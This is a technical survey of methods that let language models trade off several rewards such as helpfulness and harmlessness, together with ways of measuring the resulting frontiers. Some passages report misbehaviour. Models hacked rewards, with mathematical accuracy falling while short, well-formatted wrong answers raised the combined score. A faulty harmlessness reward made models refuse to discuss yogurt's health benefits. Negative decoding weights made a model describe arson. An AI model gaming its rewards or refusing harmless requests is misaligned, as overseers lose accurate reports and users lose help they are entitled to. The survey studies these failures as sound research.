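The direct method, multi-objective RLHF, repeats ordinary KL-penalized training for each weight vector. With weights in steps of 0.1, two rewards need 11 runs, three need 66 and five need 1,001. The method doesn't assume that the models resemble one another, and each finished model takes no more compute to run than any other. Researchers therefore use the results of multi-objective RLHF as the standard for judging methods that need less training.

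Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, made each run cheaper by removing the reinforcement learning. Their method, MODPO, extends DPO to several rewards. It uses the closed form of the KL-penalized optimum, by which β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) equals the weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant for each prompt. Solving for one reward k gives

rₖ(x, y) = (1/wₖ) · [β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) − Σ wⱼrⱼ(x, y)] + constant

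where the sum covers the other rewards. The model learns to predict people's comparisons on reward k with this expression in place of a reward model, while ordinary reward models supply the other rewards. The constant cancels in each comparison.

Suppose people compare the detailed answer B with the careful answer C on safety, and both rewards have weight 0.5. C leads by 0.4 on safety and trails by 0.2 on helpfulness. The expression equals the safety lead when C's lead in β · log(π/π₀) is 0.1, since (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.4. C's lead in the weighted sum is also 0.1 (0.65 against 0.55).

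On a safety task, MODPO balanced helpfulness and harmlessness at least as well as multi-objective RLHF, and Zhou and colleagues report that it needed a third of the computation. But it still trains a separate model for each weight vector. The formula also divides by wₖ, so errors in the other reward models matter more as wₖ approaches zero.

### Averaging the parameters of experts

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, reduced the number of runs to one per reward. Each run starts from the same pretrained model and produces an *expert* in one reward. For any weights, the developer then averages the experts' parameters:

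θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + wₙθₙ

Averaging two unrelated networks usually fails, because different parameters can represent the same function. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which reversing the signs of two matrices in an attention layer leaves the model's output unchanged. Averaging the original and reversed matrices equally gives zero, so the averaged layer no longer works. Models trained briefly from a shared starting point usually stay close enough to each other to avoid this.

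Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses. The first is that an averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the experts' scores. This is a modest requirement, because picking an expert at random for each conversation already achieves that average. In the drain-cleaner example without a KL penalty, one expert always answers A and the other always answers D, so a model with average rewards of (0.5, 0.5) would satisfy the hypothesis, even though C dominates it. The second, stronger hypothesis is that the averaged models cover the frontier.

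The experiments with LLaMA-7B supported both hypotheses fairly well. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each method's frontier and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. For news summaries, the area was 0.367 with averaging and 0.340 with separate training runs. For Reddit summaries, averaging was slightly better, at 1.176 compared with 1.186.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show why the second hypothesis can fail. Their example has two parameters and two rewards:

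r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The experts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so an equal average gives (2, 0). The best parameters for equal weights are (2, −0.6), because the second reward is four times as sensitive to y as the first and pulls the solution toward y = −1. The averaged model has rewards of (−2, −5). It isn't on the frontier, because the best model for weights of 0.7 and 0.3 scores higher on both rewards, at about (−1.96, −4.13).

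Bone Soups trains each expert on a mixture of rewards instead. The main reward gets a weight b between 0.5 and 1, and the others share the rest equally. With b = 0.6, averaging the two new experts equally gives about (2, −0.58). The weighted sum is then −2.601, compared with −2.600 at the optimum and −3.5 for the original average.

The developer then chooses coefficients so that the weighted sum of the experts' training weights equals the user's weights. With b = 0.7, a user who wants weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gets coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25. A user who wants 0.8 and 0.2 needs coefficients of 1.25 and −0.25, which extrapolates past the first expert and relies on the parameters behaving linearly outside the range between the two experts.

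Xie and colleagues choose b with short trial runs. Lee and colleagues found that the frontier collapsed for some values of b, including the 0.6 that the original paper recommends. With b = 0.7, Bone Soups had a larger hypervolume than Rewarded Soups on all three pairs of rewards they tested.

Both methods need experts with the same architecture and starting point. If the weights are fixed, the developer averages the experts once and runs a single model. If every user sends different weights, the server has to average again for each request. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* that this becomes expensive in production.

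### Mixing the experts' next-token probabilities

Shi and colleagues combine the experts' outputs instead of their parameters. Their method, multi-objective decoding, follows from the same closed form as MODPO. Suppose each expert is the optimum for its own reward, with the same β and reference policy, so that πᵢ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(rᵢ(x, y)/β) / Zᵢ(x). Raise each expert's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results. The weights add up to 1, so π₀ appears once:

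π₁(y|x)^w₁ · … · πₙ(y|x)^wₙ = π₀(y|x) · exp((w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)/β) / (Z₁^w₁ · … · Zₙ^wₙ)

The denominator doesn't depend on the response, so the product, once rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, is exactly the KL-penalized optimum for the weighted sum. The developer gets it without further training.

In the drain-cleaner example with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the helpfulness expert answers C 1.6% of the time and the safety expert 4.7%. The equally weighted product of the two experts answers C 52.7% of the time, the same as direct training. The product gives A and D less often than C because, for each, one expert almost never gives that answer, while both experts occasionally give C.

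A language model can't apply this formula to whole responses, because it would have to add up the products for all possible texts. It generates one token at a time, so multi-objective decoding multiplies the experts' probabilities for the next token. The exact probability of a token t after the text so far is proportional to

Π πᵢ(t | text so far)^wᵢ × Σ Π πᵢ(c | text so far, t)^wᵢ

where the sum covers all continuations c. Token-by-token mixing leaves out the second factor. That factor is 1 if the experts agree about how the response should continue, and it is smaller the more they disagree.

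The omission can greatly change which response is produced. Suppose the full answer A and the refusal D both begin with "I", and the other responses each begin with a different word. Both experts are very likely to begin with "I", one as the start of an answer and the other as the start of a refusal. Token-by-token mixing then starts with "I" 95.8% of the time and ends in A or D with equal probability. It gives C only 2.9% of the time instead of 52.7%. Shi and colleagues use a greedy version that always takes the highest-scoring token, so it would also begin with "I". They acknowledge that working token by token may reduce performance.

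Their experiments suggest the loss is often tolerable. With three equally weighted LLaMA2-7B experts in helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, multi-objective decoding achieved 12.8% more total reward than averaging the experts' parameters. For harmlessness and humour, it did worse than training a separate model for each weighting. In Xiong and Singh's experiment on harmlessness and helpfulness, averaging parameters did better than multi-objective decoding at two of the five weightings.

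The experts can have different sizes and architectures as long as they share a vocabulary. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other on general feedback. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the combination solved 45.1% of coding problems and 44% of mathematics problems, compared with 41.7% and 33% for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, it solved only 22.0% of the coding problems, fewer than any of the three models alone.

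The method also allows negative weights. With a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the model described how to set fire to a house. Anyone who can choose the weights freely can therefore use a safety expert to make a model more dangerous.

Each token requires running every expert, so the method takes about n times as much compute as using one model. A 2026 extension, RMOD, keeps the model fixed and recomputes at every token which weighting of the rewards is served worst. Lee and colleagues say its purpose is to avoid asking anyone for weights.

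### One model that takes weights or targets as input

*Rewards-in-Context* (2024) trains a single model by supervised learning. As Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, describe it, the developer scores each response in a dataset, writes the scores into the prompt and trains the model to reproduce the response. The model thereby learns which responses go with which scores. To use it, someone has to turn the desired weights into target scores. With n rewards, the target for reward i is its maximum if wᵢ is at least 1/n. Otherwise it is

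minimum + n · wᵢ · (maximum − minimum)

The formula requires known reward ranges, and it can produce target combinations that no response achieves. In the drain-cleaner example, equal weights give a target of 1 on both helpfulness and safety. The training data contains no such response, so the model has to extrapolate.

Rewards-in-Context is simple to train and requires no extra copies of the model when used. Gupta and colleagues found that it covered a wide range of trade-offs early but soon stopped improving. When Lee and colleagues rescored its responses with reward models not used in training, its frontier shrank and fell far below those of methods trained by reinforcement learning. The model had apparently learned the quirks of particular reward models more than the qualities they were supposed to measure.

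Panacea, also from 2024, puts the reward weights into the model's parameters. It uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small trainable matrix to each layer. Panacea factors each of these matrices and uses the reward weights as some of the scaling factors, so changing the reward weights changes every layer. During training, it draws reward weights uniformly at random, with extra emphasis on weightings that count only one reward, and maximizes the average return over the draws. This optimizes intermediate trade-offs directly, unlike methods that combine experts, but it puts no extra emphasis on weightings that are difficult for the model.

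Gupta and colleagues put the weights in the prompt. In their method, MO-ODPO, each training step follows the same sequence:

1. Draw a weight vector at random and write it before the user's question.
2. Generate two responses with the current model and score both on every reward.
3. Mark the response with the higher weighted sum as preferred and update the model with DPO.

The model learns to use the weights only from pairs whose preferred response depends on them. C is preferred to B when the helpfulness weight is below 2/3, and B is preferred when it is higher. C is preferred to the vague answer E at every weight, so that pair improves the model without making it more adjustable. Gupta and colleagues also rescaled each reward to roughly 0 to 1 so that differences in scale wouldn't distort the weighted sum.

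In tests with Google's PaLM 2 on assistant and summarization tasks, MO-ODPO's frontier dominated those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and a prompt-based model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. It did not dominate the frontier of a version of Rewarded Soups whose experts used the same online DPO training. Those experts achieved the highest individual rewards, but averaging their weights gave worse trade-offs between the rewards than MO-ODPO did.

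MO-ODPO draws its weights from a *Dirichlet distribution* with parameter α. At α = 1 every weighting is equally likely, while lower values favour the extremes and higher values favour even weights. On the assistant task, a low α produced a model that was either helpful or harmless and couldn't balance the two. On summarization, a high α produced nearly the same trade-off whatever the prompt specified. Gupta and colleagues found by trial that the best values were 1.0 and 0.7.

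Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the wide frontier with LLaMA-2-7B and low-rank adaptation. Even after four passes through the data, the model's trade-offs barely changed with the reward weights. They attribute the difference to their setup, since the original experiments used full fine-tuning, a larger model and longer training.

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to set the reward weights for each prompt, then transforms the weights and adds them to the model's last hidden state. It trains the two networks in alternation. The method computes reference weights from the rewards of the model's own response, giving larger weights to higher rewards. If a response scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, the reference weight on helpfulness is 0.62 at a temperature of 1. These reference weights reflect which rewards are already high, so we can't tell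 from them whether the user or the developer would want more safety.

### Spreading several policies apart

Mukherjee and colleagues' method, HaM, uses no weights. It trains several policies together to maximize their hypervolume, and a person then chooses among the finished policies. With two rewards and two policies, the hypervolume is the sum of the areas of the policies' rectangles minus their overlap. C alone has a hypervolume of 0.42. Adding a second copy of C contributes nothing, while adding B raises the total to 0.48. The objective therefore favours policies that are both good and different from each other.

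The policies share one network and differ only in the last layer, so storing five takes little more memory than storing one. The exact formula adds or subtracts a term for every nonempty subset of the policies, which gives 31 terms for five policies and about a million for 20. Random sampling can approximate the result with less computation.

HaM scores a policy by how probable the policy makes the responses in a fixed dataset, with each response weighted by its reward, rather than by the rewards of the responses the policy generates. This limits how far the policies can spread. If the five drain-cleaner responses were equally common in the data, the policy with the best helpfulness score would give each response in proportion to its helpfulness. It would give A only 36% of the time and average 0.77 for helpfulness and 0.29 for safety, although a mixture of A and C with the same helpfulness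 has a safety of 0.40.

In experiments with models of 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, HaM dominated Rewards-in-Context and a weighted-sum baseline on harmlessness and humour in all three settings. On harmlessness and helpfulness, it dominated both methods in one setting, only the weighted-sum baseline in another and neither in the third. Each point in these comparisons is one policy's average on one cluster of prompts, so some of the apparent range comes from differences between prompts. A newer method, PALM, chooses a small portfolio of policies with a guarantee for every weighting of the rewards, and HaM's five policies have no such guarantee.

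### MAESTRO

MAESTRO (Lee et al., October 2026) keeps the weights in the prompt but changes which weights are used in training. A typical prompt begins "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and includes a short description of each objective. PPO trains the model on the corresponding weighted sum of rewards, with a KL penalty.

Lee and colleagues argue that an average over a fixed distribution of weightings can hide poor results on some of them. Suppose 10% of the weightings are difficult. A change that raises the return by 0.1 on the other 90% and lowers it by 0.1 on the difficult ones improves the average by 0.08, so training would favor it. MAESTRO counters this with an adversary that shifts the distribution toward the weightings with the lowest returns.

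The adversary controls a Dirichlet distribution with a separate parameter αᵢ for each reward. All of them start at 1. In each round, the algorithm draws eight weight vectors, generates a response for each and updates

αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−η · gᵢ)

where η is the step size and gᵢ is the average over the eight responses of

(return − average return) · (log wᵢ − expected value of log wᵢ)

If responses with a large weight on helpfulness do worse than average, g is negative for helpfulness and its α rises, so large helpfulness weights become more common. If responses with even weights do worst, α rises for both rewards and more of the sampled weights are close to even. The model then trains on 64 prompts with weights drawn from the new distribution.

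For the adversary's update, MAESTRO replaces each reward with a score from 0 to 1 based on how the response compares with the others in the batch. This keeps a reward with a large scale from dominating, and the reward ranges don't need to be known. The adversary shifts a whole distribution over weightings because concentrating on the single worst one would make training jump whenever a different weighting became the worst.

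A well-trained model can still have a low return at some weightings, because the best possible return there is low. In the drain-cleaner example without a KL penalty, the best possible weighted sum is 1 when only one reward counts and about 0.64 at a helpfulness weight of 7/11. Even a perfect model would have its lowest returns at intermediate weights, so the adversary would keep choosing those weights for training. Measuring the avoidable loss would require knowing the best possible return for each weighting, which separate training runs provide.

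Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on two sets of assistant prompts, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and on Reddit summaries. For the assistant prompts, they paired helpfulness with harmlessness and with humour, and on BeaverTails they also combined all three. For the summaries, they paired quality with faithfulness to the post. With two rewards, they tested each method at 11 weightings. The training cost in the table is for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails, and the other figures are averages over five random seeds. The lowest return is the weighted sum of rewards at the weighting where the method performs worst.

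| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Lowest return, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, summaries | Lowest return, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model per weighting | 101.94 | – | – | – | – |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.29 | 0.92 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 0.41 | 1.47 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.02 | 1.32 | −0.24 |
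| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.32 | 0.79 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 0.76 | 1.48 | −0.28 |

Each of the 11 separate runs took about 9.3 GPU hours, so training an adjustable model with MAESTRO took roughly as much compute as training one fixed model. Lee and colleagues report that the adjustable model matched or exceeded the separate models on the assistant tasks, but the evidence for this comes from plotted frontiers, because the results over five seeds don't include the separate models.

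MAESTRO's lead on harmlessness and helpfulness was much larger than the variation between seeds. Its lead on humour and helpfulness was wider still, with a hypervolume of 8.87 against 6.98 for Bone Soups. On summaries, the two methods had nearly the same hypervolume, and MAESTRO's lowest return was the second worst of the five. There was also less to gain on summaries, because the reward models for quality and faithfulness conflicted less. They ranked pairs of responses the same way 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave almost the same summaries at every weighting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly.

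Some baselines may have been at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues had to write their own version of Panacea. They also ran Bone Soups without its final extrapolation step, because the published code tunes that step on data that overlap with the training set. However, they tested Bone Soups at three learning rates, and MAESTRO had the better frontier at each.

To isolate the adversary's contribution, they also trained the same model with fixed distributions at α = 0.5, 1 and 5. Of the three, α = 5 was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness, where MAESTRO improved on it modestly, but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where MAESTRO's gain was much larger. The adversary's main advantage is therefore that the developer doesn't have to find a suitable α for every pair of rewards.

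The model's ability to follow weights also generalised to a new pair of objectives. After training on harmlessness and helpfulness, it could trade humour against helpfulness when the prompt named those objectives instead. Its responses covered four to five times the range of the untrained model's responses to the same prompts.

MAESTRO still outperformed the other methods when Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with new reward models, but this test revealed a fault in the original harmlessness reward for HH-RLHF. Models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt, and the original reward model had rewarded these refusals. When a reward is faulty, a method that covers the frontier accurately gives users the faulty behavior if they put a high weight on that reward.

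The experiments used a 2023 model and answers of at most 128 tokens, so they don't show how well a current model would follow the weights in a long conversation. Gupta and colleagues note that weights in a prompt guide the response but can't guarantee it. Whoever writes the prompt also controls the weights, so a developer who needs a minimum level of safety would have to set that part of the prompt and prevent users from changing it.

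## Measuring a frontier when the rewards are imperfect

A model that takes reward weights as input produces one point in reward space for each weighting. Another method produces a different set of points, and often neither set dominates the other. Researchers therefore compare the sets with summary numbers, which can rank them differently even when the rewards are exact. When the reward models have errors, a frontier that scores better under them can also mean worse answers.

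### Hypervolume and its reference point

With two rewards, the hypervolume of a set is the area between its points and a chosen reference point. The single responses A to D cover 0.48 when the reference point is (0, 0). A and D add nothing to this area, because each scores zero on one reward and so its rectangle has no area. When the reference point is (−0.5, −0.5), the same responses cover 1.73, and removing A lowers this to 1.63.

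The last column of the table shows a different measure. It is the highest weighted sum that any response in the set achieves at each helpfulness weight, averaged over weights from 0 to 1.

| Responses | Area from (0, 0) | Area from (−0.5, −0.5) | Area from (0, 0), with mixtures | Average best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.48 | 1.73 | 0.65 | 0.773 |
| Without A | 0.48 | 1.63 | 0.61 | 0.733 |
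| Without B | 0.42 | 1.67 | 0.65 | 0.773 |
| Without C | 0.24 | 1.49 | 0.55 | 0.753 |
| Without D | 0.48 | 1.58 | 0.56 | 0.723 |

Moving the reference point farther away increases the hypervolume that A and D add but doesn't change what B and C add. According to *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013), the reference point determines which parts of the front are covered. Moving it can also reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose one method produces only C and another produces A, B and D. With the reference point at (0, 0), the first method has the larger hypervolume (0.42 to 0.24), but with it at (−0.5, −0.5), the second does (1.49 to 1.32).

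Mukherjee and colleagues put the reference point at (0, 0) after rescaling the rewards, so a policy that scores zero on either reward adds nothing to their training objective. In the MAESTRO experiments, Lee and colleagues took the worst score on each reward across all methods and weightings, and set the reference point a tenth of the range below it. This treats the compared methods alike, but adding one very poor method would move the reference point for all of them and favour those with extreme policies.

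According to Branke (2023), *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, hypervolume is one of only two known metrics that always give a strictly better value to a set that dominates another. The reference point must be worse than every policy on every reward, and (0, 0) fails this condition for policies A and D. If two methods share the same rewards and a valid reference point, the one with the larger hypervolume is therefore not dominated by the other. The larger hypervolume doesn't show that it dominates the other method, or that users get the trade-offs they ask for. Hypervolumes from papers with different reward models or reference points aren't comparable.

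### Coverage and obedience to the weights

Removing response C lowers the average best weighted sum by only 0.02, compared with 0.04 for A and 0.05 for D, although C contributes by far the most area. This measure treats all weights as equally likely, so a developer whose users mostly want balanced answers would value C more.

Both measures assume that someone picks the best policy from the set, but a user who types weights into a prompt gets whatever the model returns for those weights. Lee and colleagues therefore also measured average return, the mean weighted sum of rewards that each method achieved at the weights it was given. On summaries, Panacea had the smallest hypervolume of the five methods but the highest average return, at 0.67. MAESTRO had the largest hypervolume and an average return of 0.60.

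They also report the gap between a method's best and worst returns across the weightings, and warn that a small gap can mean the model ignores the weights. In the drain-cleaner example, a model that always answers C has returns between 0.6 and 0.7, a gap of 0.1. A model that gives the best response at every weight has a gap of 0.36.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, propose two further measures, which they tested on simulated cities that allocate resources to competing needs. The first is the share of a model's points that none of its other points dominate. On three problems with five objectives, only 16%, 9% and 22% of the points from a method with high coverage were undominated, so a user who asked for one trade-off would often have done better on every objective by asking for another. But a high share isn't enough either, since a model that gives the vague answer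 E at every weighting has no dominated points.

The second measure, the ordering score, is a rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the reward the model achieves on it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On a problem with 100 resources and 100 needs, a network designed to process the dependency graph had about four times the hypervolume of a plain network, but a lower ordering score (0.67, compared with 0.86 for the plain network). The ordering score does not measure how much the reward changes, so a model whose helpfulness rises only from 0.60 to 0.61 as the weight goes from 0 to 1 can still score 1.

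Researchers can also measure how far a set falls short of the true frontier. For their smaller problems, Jiang, Wang and colleagues enumerated every allocation and divided each method's hypervolume by the best possible hypervolume. For a language model, separate training runs for each weighting have to take the place of the true frontier.

### Better scores and worse answers

Suppose a safety grader mistakenly gives the vague answer E a score of 0.75 instead of 0.4. E then appears undominated, and the hypervolume from (0, 0) rises from 0.48 to 0.50, even though C is actually more helpful and safer than E. Training makes such errors more common because it reinforces high-scoring responses even when the scores are wrong.

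*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the standard experiment on imperfect rewards, which Gao and colleagues introduced. A large "gold" reward model stands in for people and labels the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model. Training a policy on the smaller model almost always raises the score that model gives it, but the gold score rises only up to a point.

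A reward model's errors don't always produce this pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks all responses correctly. The errors matter when they favour the behaviour that training encourages. With several rewards, though, a constant error is harmless in a weighted sum but not in a product or under the worst-off rule.

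Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, extended the experiment to combined rewards. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for matching the wording of a reference reply and one for matching its intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for true quality, they averaged other automatic measures of wording and variety. When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell, and they call the reward's value where quality peaked its *proxy point*. They then fitted a surface to the quality observed at different pairs of reward values, which peaked at a different pair from the two separate proxy points.

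A made-up formula shows how this can happen. Let a and b be the two scores, and let

quality = 2a + 2b − a² − b² − ab

where the last term represents a flaw that both rewards encourage, such as padding. If b stays at zero, quality peaks at a = 1. If both scores rise together, it peaks when each is 2/3, at a value of 1.33. Training until both reach 1 gives a quality of 1, no better than training on one reward alone.

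The best method in the study keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while holding each reward at its joint proxy point. The weights adjust during training like the multipliers on minimum-score constraints, except that they can become negative when a score exceeds its target. This method achieved higher quality than fixed weights chosen from 10 trial runs and was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did using the separate proxy points. But Moskovitz and colleagues used the same quality measure to set the targets and to judge the results, so they didn't test whether people would prefer the replies.

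Later work has taken up parts of this approach. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied it to a learned reward model, repeating the search for the proxy point and keeping the most cautious value. It used only one reward, so it couldn't test how rewards interact. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* gives an update rule under which the final policy converges, which fills a gap that Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledged in their own guarantee.

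### Combined rewards that hide a decline

A combined reward can mislead even when each component is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with equal weights on correctness, format and length. Between training steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 because the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. Short, well-formatted but wrong answers then filled most groups of samples, which left few correct answers to learn from.

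The proposed remedy, AMRP, raises a reward's weight when its score lags behind the others, fluctuates or stops improving. The table gives averages over three mathematics tests for Qwen3-4B. It includes a version of the earlier method DRBO that adjusts weights according to each reward's recent changes.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
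| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with fixed weights lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points, but the mean still ranks it above AMRP because the mean repeats the weighting that caused the drop. The separate scores are more informative because they show that DRBO dominates fixed weights, AMRP dominates the untrained model, and neither DRBO nor AMRP dominates the other. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern of failure in a search agent trained on a weighted sum, whose grounding, cost and redundancy improved while its share of exactly correct answers fell.

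### Choosing among noisy points

Averaging a reward over a limited set of prompts gives only an estimate, even if the reward is unbiased. Branke distinguishes three errors that can result: the frontier can leave out an undominated policy, it can include a dominated one, or the person choosing can pick the wrong policy from a correct list.

Noise also inflates the metrics. Suppose two policies both have true averages of (0.6, 0.7), but one measures (0.65, 0.65) and the other (0.55, 0.75). The errors average to zero, but the measured hypervolume is about 0.48 instead of 0.42, the same increase as from adding B. In one of Branke's examples, where lower values are better, more noise improved the apparent average value of a set of solutions from 12.7 to 7.1, while the true value of the solutions people would have picked worsened from 13.0 to 13.4. He recommends choosing by the measured scores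 and then judging the choice by its true value, which for a language model means testing it on new prompts.

The number of prompts needed depends on the metric. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound on the error in hypervolume when they estimate their policies' scores from a random batch. With two rewards and five policies, they need about 26,500 examples to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The bound covers the worst case, so typical errors should be smaller.

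The policy that looks best is also likely to have been lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement for the best-looking of K candidates on a fresh test set as

(1 − h²) · σ · κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is how many standard deviations the highest of K scores lies above the mean on average. Suppose ten policies have true scores with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the measurement noise is equally large. Then σ is 0.028, h² is 0.5 and κ is about 1.54, so the winner looks about 0.022 better than it is. Picking a winner at each of 11 weightings repeats this error along the whole frontier.

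Retesting the winner on new prompts removes this bias. Statistical corrections are an alternative when retesting is impractical, but *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best one depends on the decision maker's aim and on how large the real differences are.

### Checks on a reported frontier

The simplest check is to score the finished responses with judges that weren't used in training. Lee and colleagues exposed the weakness of Rewards-in-Context this way. But new judges can still make the same mistakes as the old ones. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes that groups of reward models reduce over-optimization but can keep errors that the models share.

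Checking one component against overall success can also mislead. Suppose an answer succeeds only if it is both safe and helpful. A developer tests the safety grader by how often it ranks a success above a failure. As the model becomes safer, most remaining failures are safe but unhelpful, and a safety grader can't separate them from successes. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a perfect grader then scores 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failures that meet the grader's own criterion. In a mathematics experiment with a format check, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96 during training, so a perfect check's score fell from 0.92 to 0.52, barely above chance. The paper recommends testing each grader on the kind of failure it is meant to detect and keeping such failures in its training data.

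A fair comparison also requires policies at similar distances from the reference policy, because moving further from it can increase reward. Lee and colleagues got better frontiers from MAESTRO with a weaker KL penalty and a larger permitted distance, but they acknowledge that the extra distance may explain part of the gain.

Error bars should cover both the choice of test prompts and the randomness of training. For example, MAESTRO's hypervolume on summaries had a standard deviation of 0.111 over five training runs, far more than its lead of 0.008 over Bone Soups. The data therefore don't show that either method is better. Averaging hypervolumes over runs doesn't remove the upward bias from noise, so error bars on the individual frontier points are also useful.

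Published studies apply these checks unevenly. Repeated runs are fairly common. Lee and colleagues, Moskovitz and colleagues, and the GD²PO study each used five, and the ORPG study used three. The mathematics results for AMRP have no error bars. Studies use separate judges less consistently. The ORPG study, for example, tested its models with the same reward models that trained them.

Human comparison is expensive, and Lee et al. and Moskovitz et al. both rely on automatic scores. OpenAI's studies of rule-based rewards and safe completions did use human reviewers. Zhu et al. asked users to rate answers from 1 to 5 and report that satisfaction was 11.3% higher with their method and that the ratings correlated positively with their welfare score. But these human studies each compared a few finished models, and a human test of a whole frontier would need separate ratings at many weightings.

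## Small portfolios of policies to choose from

People can test four or five policies thoroughly, but not a whole frontier. A *portfolio* is a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every weighting of the rewards. The developer builds the portfolio, and someone later picks a policy from it.

### Why choose after training

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* that few people can put numbers on how much scenery, traffic and road surface matter to them in a route, but they can say which of two options they prefer. Stated weights can also mislead. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* describes a user who thinks helpfulness is three times as important as harmlessness, but finds that the policy trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 doesn't behave as intended. In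 the drain-cleaner example without a KL penalty, those weights select A, which has a safety of zero. The same user might well choose C after seeing both answers.

A model that takes weights in its prompt doesn't solve this, because the user still has to supply the weights. The developer also can't test such a model at every setting.

In the drain-cleaner example, A, C and D cover every weighting with no loss. If the developer can offer only one of them, C is the best choice. Its largest loss is 0.4, which occurs when only helpfulness counts. The best pair is A and D, with a largest loss of 0.15 at equal weights. Since the best pair doesn't include the best single policy, a developer who adds policies one at a time can end up with a poor set.

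*Coverage* here means a good score for every weighting, including balanced ones. *Few for Many* (2024) instead aims to find a few solutions, perhaps five for 100 or more objectives, so that each objective has at least one solution that serves it well. A and D would meet that aim perfectly but would not suit anyone who wants a balance.

### How PALM builds a portfolio

PALM, the method in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, starts with a grid of weight vectors. One reward gets a provisional weight of 1, and each of the others gets a value from the list

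0, α, α(1 + μ), α(1 + μ)², …, 1

PALM gives each reward in turn a weight of 1, takes the other weights from the list, and divides them all by their total so that they add up to 1. With α = 0.2 and μ = 0.4, the list is 0, 0.20, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 and 1, which gives 13 weight vectors for two rewards.

The steps in the list are proportional because a small weight is sensitive to small changes. An even grid with steps of 0.1 represents the weights (0.95, 0.05) by (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight. Proportional steps alone would need infinitely many points near zero, so PALM leaves a gap between 0 and α.

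Training a policy for every grid point would take a lot of compute, so PALM trains one only where it can't prove that an existing policy is good enough. The proof needs an upper limit on the best possible score at a weighting PALM hasn't trained a policy for. Because each policy's score is linear in the weights, the best score at a weighting between two others is at most the corresponding average of the best scores at those two, which gives one such limit.

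Suppose the grid for the drain-cleaner example has helpfulness weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the developer wants at least 90% of the best score at each. Training at the two ends gives D and A, each with a score of 1. At 0.5 both score 0.5, but the upper limit is 1, so PALM trains a policy there and gets C, with 0.65. At 0.25 the upper limit is now the average of 1 and 0.65, or 0.825. D scores 0.75 there, which is more than 90% of 0.825, so PALM doesn't train another policy. The same calculation shows A is good enough at 0.75, so three training runs cover all five grid points.

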